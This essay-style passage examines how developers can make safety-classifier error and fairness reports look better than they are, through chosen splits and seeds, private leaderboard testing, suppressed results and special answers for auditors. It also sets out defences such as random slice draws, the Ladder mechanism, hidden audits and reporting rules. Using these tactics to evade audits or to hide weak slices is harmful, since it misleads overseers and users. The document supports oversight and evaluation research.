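| Model | Average difference, ten splits | Difference on one chosen split |
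|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average, but it looked the fairest on the chosen split. A company that wanted to keep using it could report only that split. Black and colleagues emphasise that this can also happen by accident, when someone tests a single split that happens to be flattering. They got a similar result with German credit data, where logistic regression's average difference was 9.2% and its smallest was 0.8%.

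Where a developer tests can matter even more than the split. When Black and colleagues trained and tested logistic regression in one area of Boston, the difference was 8.7%, but in another area it was 30.6%. Similarly, a safety classifier that looks fair on formal written Hindi could do much worse on Hindi as people type it on their phones.

A developer can even try different random seeds, the numbers that start off a program's random choices, and pick those that give favourable results. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates researchers who report only the seeds that favour their method. In 1,000 runs, a standard significance test wrongly showed an improvement 141 to 191 times, depending on the setting. With randomly chosen seeds, it would have done so about 50 times.

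The clearest case in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

To measure the advantage of publishing only the highest of several scores, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so chance could easily explain the first gap. This supports their argument, because a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from chance.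 Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but the test with identical models doesn't depend on trusting their motives.

Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a safety classifier that all have a true FPR of 5%, and tests each on a different set of 100 harmless prompts. On average, the lowest measured FPR will be about 2%. The same effect makes the worst of many slices look worse than it is. Choosing the best-scoring version is sensible, but the developer should then test it again on new prompts instead of publishing the score that got it chosen.

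Developers also have honest reasons to change a test. Before testing Fable 5.1's resistance to automated cyberattack requests, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked in its updated test environment and added seven. It also ran three older models on the new set. This lets readers compare the models fairly, although outsiders can't check whether the safeguards did badly on the removed tasks.

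### Training on the test's style

A developer can get an unrealistically good score without ever training on the test questions, by training on material from the same sources or with the same templates. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 2% on harmless requests that resemble the test and 10% on all others. If one real request in ten resembles the test, the true rate is

$$0.1 \times 2\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 9.2\%$$

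but the report will say 2%.

Singh and colleagues measured this effect for chat models. They trained several versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share from Chatbot Arena. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks, so much of the gain was probably specific to the style of the test.

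The BanglaShield classifier's very low miss rates may partly reflect the same effect, without any deception. Public collections of harmful Bangla prompts are scarce, so researchers who need training and test data will often take both from the same source.

Tests run by outsiders can also leak to the developer. Companies that run their own models on Chatbot Arena receive every prompt that users send to those models. Similarly, a tester who sends 1,000 Swahili prompts to a safeguard through the developer's API reveals those prompts to the developer. If the developer later trains on flagged traffic, parts of the test could unintentionally end up in the training data.

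Raji and Buolamwini considered whether the face analysis companies had fitted their products to the original test. The photographs hadn't been shared, but the 2018 paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. The later celebrity test suggests the improvement was real, at least for Microsoft, whose gender gap was only 0.25 points on completely different photographs. This isn't conclusive, because companies may have trained their products on many pictures of celebrities.

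### Losing the worst-served users

Users can improve a published rate by giving up. In the invented service from the first section, biology makes up 3% of harmless sessions and the classifier blocks all of them, for a pooled FPR of 3.97%. If half the biology users leave, the rate becomes

$$\frac{0.97\% + 1.5\%}{97\% + 1.5\%} = \frac{2.47\%}{98.5\%} \approx 2.5\%$$

The developer could truthfully report that over-blocking fell by more than a third, although the classifier hasn't changed. If all the biology users leave, the rate falls to 1%.

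A classifier's overall false positive rate (FPR) can fall without the classifier improving, because users whose harmless requests are blocked stop sending them. Reporting a separate rate for each slice mostly prevents this. If the classifier blocks every harmless biology request, the biology FPR stays at 100% for as long as anyone asks about biology. But the FPR within a slice can still fall when some users leave. Suppose pupils send 900 harmless biology requests, of which the classifier blocks 5%, and virologists send 100, all of which it blocks. The biology FPR is 14.5%, but it falls to 5% once the virologists leave.

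Some blocked users try again instead of leaving. If the remaining half of the biology users start a second session after every block, biology returns to 3% of sessions and the pooled rate returns to 3.97%. A rise or fall in the rate for real traffic is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many people in each slice still use the product.

Nobody has published figures on how many scientists or security workers stopped using Fable 5 because of its safeguards, but Anthropic itself recommends that people whose cybersecurity work can't run on Fable apply for verified access to Opus 5. This helps those users, but it also removes some of the most frequently blocked requests from Fable's traffic.

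### Not reporting at all

A developer with embarrassing results can keep them private. Suppose ten developers measure the false positive rate in their worst slice. Five find a rate of 5% and the other five find 45%. If only the first five publish, the published figures are all accurate but average 5%, while the average across all ten is 25%.

A legal duty to publish doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, is named for the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. An employer that hasn't published one may be breaking the law or may not use any software the law covers, and a job applicant can't tell which. The same ambiguity would arise if a law required error rates only for classifiers above a certain size or only for "supported" languages, and let developers decide which ones qualified.

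The audits that employers do publish also have problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits made under the law and built software to help employers comply with it. They describe challenges with the audits' data requirements, the reliability of the data, the groups included and the choice of measures. Their company has an interest in selling better audits, but these are also the points where a developer could most easily influence a report on a safety classifier.

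Developers often don't publish figures for AI safeguards. For example, the biology rate was missing at Fable 5's launch. A missing figure doesn't show that the result is bad, because the developer may never have measured the slice or may have another reason for not publishing it.

Outsiders can measure some of what developers don't report. According to *Gender Shades*, none of the three companies' documentation gave results on existing tests of gender classification, but anyone with access to the products could test them. Fable 5's over-blocking became public in much the same way. Missed harm is harder to measure from outside, because testers have to send large numbers of harmful requests, which may get their accounts banned, and need experts to judge whether the answers are dangerous. A developer can therefore hide a high rate of missed harm more easily than a high rate of over-blocking.

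## Ways to make gaming harder

Most gaming depends on the developer knowing or controlling something about the test, such as which slices it covers, what counts as an error, or which requests come from an auditor. The remedies reduce that knowledge or control.

### Slices drawn at random

A developer that knows which five languages a report will cover can improve those and neglect the rest. Neglect becomes riskier if an outside party draws the slices at random from a long list. Suppose the list has 50 slices and the classifier performs badly on five of them. The chance that a draw of five includes at least one bad slice is

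$$1-\frac{\binom{45}{5}}{\binom{50}{5}} = 1-\frac{1{,}221{,}759}{2{,}118{,}760} \approx 42\%$$

The chance depends on how many slices the outside party tests and how many are bad:

| Slices tested, out of 50 | One bad slice | Five bad slices | Ten bad slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 42% | 69% |
| 15 | 30% | 85% | 98% |
| 25 | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Testing a random sample of slices is likely to catch widespread neglect but unlikely to catch a single bad slice. This is a serious weakness when testing for missed harm, because an attacker needs only one slice where the classifier fails. The outside party should therefore always test the slices where a miss would do the most damage, and choose only the others at random.

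The table's figures also depend on the test always recognising a bad slice. If it recognises one only 80% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of five bad slices in a draw of 15 falls from 85% to 76%. Repeating the test helps, because testing a fresh draw of five slices at each of four releases would catch at least one bad slice 89% of the time, provided the developer hadn't fixed the bad slices in the meantime.

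The draw has to come after the developer has frozen the classifier. Otherwise, the developer could spend the remaining weeks improving the five chosen slices and neglect the other 45. To prove that nothing changed, the developer can deposit a cryptographic hash of the classifier and its thresholds. This short fingerprint would no longer match if anyone altered the files. A public lottery result can then determine the draw, so neither side can influence it.

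The outside party should choose the prompts as well as the slices. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows how a company that supplies its own audit sample could make a failing data set pass a fairness test by altering it slightly, while keeping its overall distribution close to the original. An auditor who only checked whether the sample looked realistic might not notice the change.

The main drawback is the preparation. The outside party needs prompts for all 50 slices, or people on call who can write them, even though it will test only a few slices. It also has to replace the prompts after each test, because the developer may have seen them. A random draw can't find a failure in a slice that isn't on the list, so users and outside researchers should be able to add slices to the list.

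### Limits on repeated testing

A secret test set can leak even if the developer never sees the prompts, because each score the developer receives reveals a little about the labels. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on machine learning competitions such as those on Kaggle. A participant submits random yes-or-no answers to the whole test many times. By luck, about half of these submissions score slightly above 50%. The participant keeps those and takes a majority vote among them on each item. The combined answers score well above 50% on the test but are no better than guessing on new items. With 4,000 test items, 1,000 random submissions would be enough to reach about 61%.

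A developer might try hundreds of small changes to a classifier and keep those that improve the score. Some of the improvements will be luck, and they add up just as they would if the developer submitted random answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who does this in good faith. The analyst looks for variables that seem to predict the label, checks each one on a held-out set of 10,000 items, and combines the best 500. All the data were random, so the true accuracy was 50%, but the accuracy measured on the held-out set was over 63%.

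Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old one. If $R_{t-1}$ is the lowest error rate released so far and $\hat R_t$ is the new submission's error rate on the test, the participant sees

$$R_t = \begin{cases} \hat R_t \text{ (rounded)} & \text{if } \hat R_t < R_{t-1}-\eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

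The Ladder doesn't reveal small gains that come from luck, so submitters can't accumulate them. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the attack can increase an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas the Ladder's error grows at most like $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10 and the bound on the Ladder's error by about 1.3. The Ladder also does little harm to honest participants. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed.

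The Ladder has a serious drawback for safety classifiers because it never shows when a new version is worse. If an update misses more harm than the previous version, the developer still receives the old, better score. The Ladder is therefore suitable for feedback during development, but the figures for the released version have to come from a separate test. The organiser also has to stop developers from using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

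Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, in which the developer has its own test data and an outside party keeps a second, hidden set. Each time the developer asks for a result, a program compares the figures from the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the developer's own figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they disagree, it returns the hidden figure with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. In the simulation with random data, this method kept the reported accuracy within about four percentage points of the truth.

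Four points is too coarse for many slices, since it can't separate an FPR of 1% from one of 5%. The proven guarantee also requires an impractical number of hidden items, about 70 million to keep 1,000 answers within five points of the truth with a budget of ten disagreements and a 5% risk of failure. The simulation shows that the method can work with far fewer, but then nobody can say how well it will work. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the hidden set's size. A slice with a tenth as many prompts could therefore handle only about a hundredth as many bad hypotheses.

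For small slices, it is probably better to write new prompts for each official test and to publish how many times the developer took it. The count would at least show when a developer had taken the test ten times and published only one result.

### Guarantees for many groups at once

A developer can also train its classifier to meet a standard on thousands of overlapping groups, which makes it harder to hide a failure by merging slices. The best-known standard of this kind is multicalibration. A classifier's scores are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the requests with a score of 0.3 are harmful. They are multicalibrated if this is also roughly true within every group in a large collection, such as all combinations of language and subject. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that multicalibration is possible for any collection of large groups, with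 a predictor only slightly more complicated than the descriptions of the groups.

This would rule out scores that are systematically too high in one language, but it wouldn't make error rates equal. Suppose a classifier gives every request a score of 0.1 or 0.6, blocks those above 0.5, and is perfectly calibrated in two languages with 1,000 requests each:

| | Requests scoring 0.1 | Requests scoring 0.6 | FPR | FNR |
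|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 900 | 100 | 40 / 850 = 5% | 90 / 150 = 60% |
| Language B | 500 | 500 | 200 / 650 = 31% | 50 / 350 = 14% |

Honest users of language B face about six times the false positive rate. A classifier can also be calibrated in a language it doesn't understand. If 2% of requests in some language are harmful, a classifier that gives every request in that language a score of 0.02 is calibrated, but it blocks nothing. A developer that advertised multicalibration would still need to report both the false positive and false negative rates.

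The standard also requires a lot of data. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), reaching an average calibration error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples for multicalibration, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary calibration. At an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means a million examples instead of 10,000. The extra data is needed only when the number of groups grows as the required precision increases. For a small fixed list of groups, multicalibration needs about as much data as ordinary calibration.

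Small groups are the more serious problem. The simplest bound in the 2017 paper grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding slices raises it only slightly. But the bound is also inversely proportional to the sixth power of the smallest group's share of the data, so halving that share multiplies the bound by 64. The paper improves on this bound, but its guarantee still covers only large groups.

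Kearns and colleagues train classifiers directly for similar error rates across groups. Their method is a game between two programs. One searches for the group whose FPR differs most from the overall rate, giving more weight to larger groups, and the other retrains the classifier with a higher penalty for errors on that group. The programs repeat these steps until no large weighted difference remains. One version is proven to reach that point in a reasonable number of rounds. A simpler version is proven to reach it only if the number of rounds is unlimited, but it ran quickly on a crime data set with 18 protected attributes.

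This training produces a random mixture of classifiers, so a request that one blocks might pass on the next attempt. That may be tolerable in lending, where people rarely reapply right away, but attackers can resend a request as often as they like. The developer could assign each account a single classifier, but an attacker can open more accounts.

### Developers that treat auditors differently

Every remedy so far assumes that the auditor tests the same classifier that users get. A developer could break this assumption by changing the classifier after the audit or by giving auditors different results from those users would get.

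Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study the first case. They assume that the auditor may repeat its questions later, so the company has to keep its old answers but can change all the others. Suppose a classifier has to judge 2,000 harmless Hindi prompts, and an auditor tests a random 1,000 of them and finds that it blocks 5%. The company could then block all the untested prompts, which would raise the true rate to

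$$\frac{50+1{,}000}{2{,}000} = 52.5\%$$

and the auditor would get the same answers as before.

An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses can sometimes prevent this by choosing better questions. If the classifier is a threshold on a known scale, the auditor can find the threshold among 1,000 prompts with about ten well-chosen questions, and the answers determine the verdicts on all the other prompts.

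Unfortunately, modern classifiers are much more flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no auditing strategy beats random sampling, because the answer to one question places no constraint on the answers to the others. They conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send questions and read answers.

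Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room the company has left. Let $N$ be the number of prompts whose verdicts the company would want to change to widen the gap between two groups, $B$ the number that the auditor can test, and $s$ the size of the larger group. The company can always widen the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s}$$

Suppose a classifier blocks 10% of 1,000 prompts in each of two languages. The largest possible gap comes from blocking the other 900 in one language and unblocking the 100 blocked prompts in the other, so $N$ is 1,000. After testing 200 prompts, a gap of up to 80 percentage points is still possible, and after testing 900, a gap of up to 10. This is a worst case, in which the company doesn't care how well its classifier works. In experiments with ordinary models, the gap after the audit was smaller than the theoretical maximum,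 but larger audits didn't eliminate it.

The second case, special answers for auditors, has happened outside AI safety. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scam advertisements, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

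One defence is to compare the company's answers with labels that the auditor already has. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this fails if the company knows the labels, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. The defence works better if the labels are private, because a company that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more of them wrong, and the auditor can flag an unusually high error rate.

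In experiments on census data and photographs of celebrities, a company could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Larger audits, of up to 5,000 items, eliminated the hidden gap in only one of the four cases shown, which was recognising whether someone is smiling. That task is easy, so extra errors stand out. Whether a chemistry question is dangerous is much more debatable, so the developer of a safety classifier probably has more room to hide such gaps.

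Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set. In an ordinary audit of 400 prompts, split equally between two groups, a developer can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. The auditor might include a few canaries, prompts for which it already knows the real verdict because it sent them earlier from an ordinary account. If the developer changes $m$ of $n$ answers and each of $k$ canaries has a probability $q$ of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the developer is

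$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

With two changed answers, five canaries and $q = 0.8$, this is only 2%.

In the new protocol, the developer first records its answers to a pool of, for example, 2,000 prompts. The auditor then reads 400 of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. Because the developer can't tell which answers the auditor reads, it has to change many more to be confident of passing. According to the paper's formula, it would need to change 220 answers for a 95% chance of passing, and the same five canaries would then expose the changes 37% of the time.

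That figure is too optimistic, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but fewer might also be enough. If the classifier blocks about 5% of prompts in both groups, a standard approximation suggests that roughly 40 changes are enough, which lowers the chance of detection to about 8%, still four times the original 2%.

On real data sets, detection rates calculated from the same formula were often about twice those of an ordinary audit. The weakest result, and the most relevant to safety classifiers, came from a hate speech data set divided by language. The smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, and the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 canaries. The protocol takes little computing time, since one lookup takes milliseconds in a small database and under four seconds in one of eight gibibytes. However, the developer has to agree to the protocol,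 or a regulator has to impose it.

A simpler check is to send the same prompts through the official audit channel and through ordinary paid accounts. Suppose an auditor sends 500 harmless Hindi prompts this way, and the classifier blocks 12 on the ordinary accounts that it allows on the audit channel, but never does the reverse. If the two channels were equivalent, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0005. The difference could still have an innocent cause, such as stored memory or the gradual rollout of a new version, so the auditor should use new accounts and repeat the test.

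Using undisclosed accounts to measure missed harm is harder, because a developer may ban accounts that send harmful prompts. Giving the developer a list of the auditor's accounts would prevent the bans but also reveal which requests to answer carefully. A third party could hold the list instead and have the accounts restored after the test.

An auditor can check whether the developer has since changed the classifier by running the deposited version on random requests from the developer's traffic logs. If its verdicts differ from those in the logs, users aren't getting the version that passed. This requires access to private conversations, so the comparison should probably take place on the developer's computers, under the auditor's supervision.

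### What a report should contain

A few reporting rules would prevent much of the gaming that doesn't involve outright deception:

- Give the FPR and FNR for each slice at the same threshold.
- Give the counts and a confidence interval for each rate.
- Publish the list of slices, the definitions of errors and the rules for merging slices before the test.
- State the classifier's version and the dates of the freeze, the draw and the test.
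- Count intended blocks separately from mistakes, and include both in the FPR.

The last rule requires a written policy, set in advance, on what the classifier should block. Anthropic already has one for cybersecurity, with four categories of use. Testers could assign each harmless prompt to a category before the test, then count the blocks in each category. At Fable 5's launch, a report like this would have shown an FPR near 100% for biology, most of it due to policy.

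The figures in this example are invented. The developer froze version 4.2 of the classifier on 1 October 2026. An outside party drew two slices on 5 October and ran the test from 6 to 16 October, using a threshold of 0.5 in every slice.

| Slice | How chosen | Harmless prompts | Mistaken blocks | Intended blocks | FPR (95% interval) | Harmful prompts let through | FNR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
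| English, general | Fixed | 2,000 | 14 | 6 | 1.0% (0.6–1.5%) | 10 of 500 | 2.0% (1.0–3.6%) |
| Hindi, Devanagari script | Fixed | 2,000 | 52 | 8 | 3.0% (2.3–3.8%) | 25 of 500 | 5.0% (3.3–7.3%) |
| Virology, English | Fixed | 400 | 12 | 228 | 60% (55–65%) | 3 of 300 | 1.0% (0.2–2.9%) |
| Hindi, Latin letters | Random draw | 500 | 60 | 5 | 13% (10–16%) | 45 of 300 | 15% (11–20%) |
| Swahili | Random draw | 500 | 20 | 5 | 5.0% (3.3–7.3%) | 36 of 300 | 12% (9–16%) |

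A virologist can see that the policy makes the product close to useless for their work, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help much. Both error rates are much higher for Hindi written in Latin letters than in Devanagari. Changing the threshold would only lower one rate by raising the other, so the developer needs better training data for Hindi in Latin letters.

The developer should also report who wrote and labelled the prompts, how often it tested earlier versions on them, and how many people in each slice still use the product. Barocas and colleagues argue that evaluators should explain the tradeoffs behind their design so that readers know how to interpret the results. Here, that would include the reason for each fixed slice. If the developer discovers a new problem after publishing its plan, it should add a slice for it and label that slice exploratory.

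This specimen would require 5,400 harmless and 1,900 harmful prompts, a modest number for a large developer. But reporting rules can't ensure that the counts are true, and a developer could still choose easy slices for the fixed part of the list. Detecting either problem would depend on the random draw and the checks through ordinary accounts.

### Should miss rates be public?

Publishing the specimen table would also reveal that the classifier lets through 15% of harmful prompts in romanized Hindi. An attacker who knew this would need about seven attempts, on average, to get one request through. Without it, the attacker might have to try 30 harmful requests in each of 50 slices, or 1,500 in total, to find the weak one, which would give the developer many chances to notice and ban the account.

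The objection that reporting error rates helps attackers is strongest when the harm is severe and the weakness is hard to guess. Often the weakness is easy to guess, because published studies already name romanized Bangla, Swahili and Thai as weak spots in various classifiers, and a competent attacker would start there.

A framework that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners scores a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. Publishing the FNR for a slice makes a weakness easier to discover but doesn't affect the other three scores. If the model can give little dangerous help in the slice's language, or the slice mostly concerns insults, the developer has a much weaker reason to withhold the FNR.

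There are three main options:

| Option | What users learn | What attackers learn | Gaming that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish both rates | How well each slice works | Which slices are weakest | Mainly false or selective data |
| Publish only the FPR | How often they will be blocked | Little about weak spots | Raising thresholds at the expense of safety |
| Publish the FPR and give the FNR to a government institute or auditor | How often they will be blocked, plus whatever the institute confirms | Little about weak spots | Depends on the institute |

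Publishing only the FPR is the worst of the three options. It puts public pressure on the developer to block less, and nobody outside the company can see whether the classifier is missing more harmful content as a result.

Governments already do some of the testing that the third option requires. Anthropic says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Its account gives no error rates, languages or sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards were equally strong for everyone. Anthropic has also promised designated government partners early access to new models and their safeguards, and says it will share new safeguards for independent testing, but it doesn't mention results by slice in either commitment.

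The UK AI Security Institute took part in a more open exercise, the joint test of ten languages. Vij and colleagues published results by language and type of harm but didn't say which of the two models produced which results. This anonymity mostly spares the developers embarrassment and gives little protection from attackers, since anyone can download both models and test them. The prompts are also public, so other researchers can repeat the test, but developers can now train on them.

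Combining these approaches would probably work best. Developers would publish the FPR for every slice, and the FNR for every slice where the harm is limited. For severe harms such as bioweapons, they would give the full FNR table to an institute or auditor, which would publicly confirm whether every slice is below a stated ceiling, such as 5%. If a slice failed, the institute would give the developer a deadline to fix it and then publish the old figure. Software security researchers commonly handle vulnerabilities similarly.

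The arrangement depends on an institute that has the staff to test many languages and the independence to announce a failure. A national institute may care most about attacks on its own country and about the languages its citizens speak. This matters less for over-blocking, because users everywhere could check the published FPRs themselves. Institutes from several countries could share the work of testing for missed harm, as they did in the joint exercise, with each testing the languages its staff speak.
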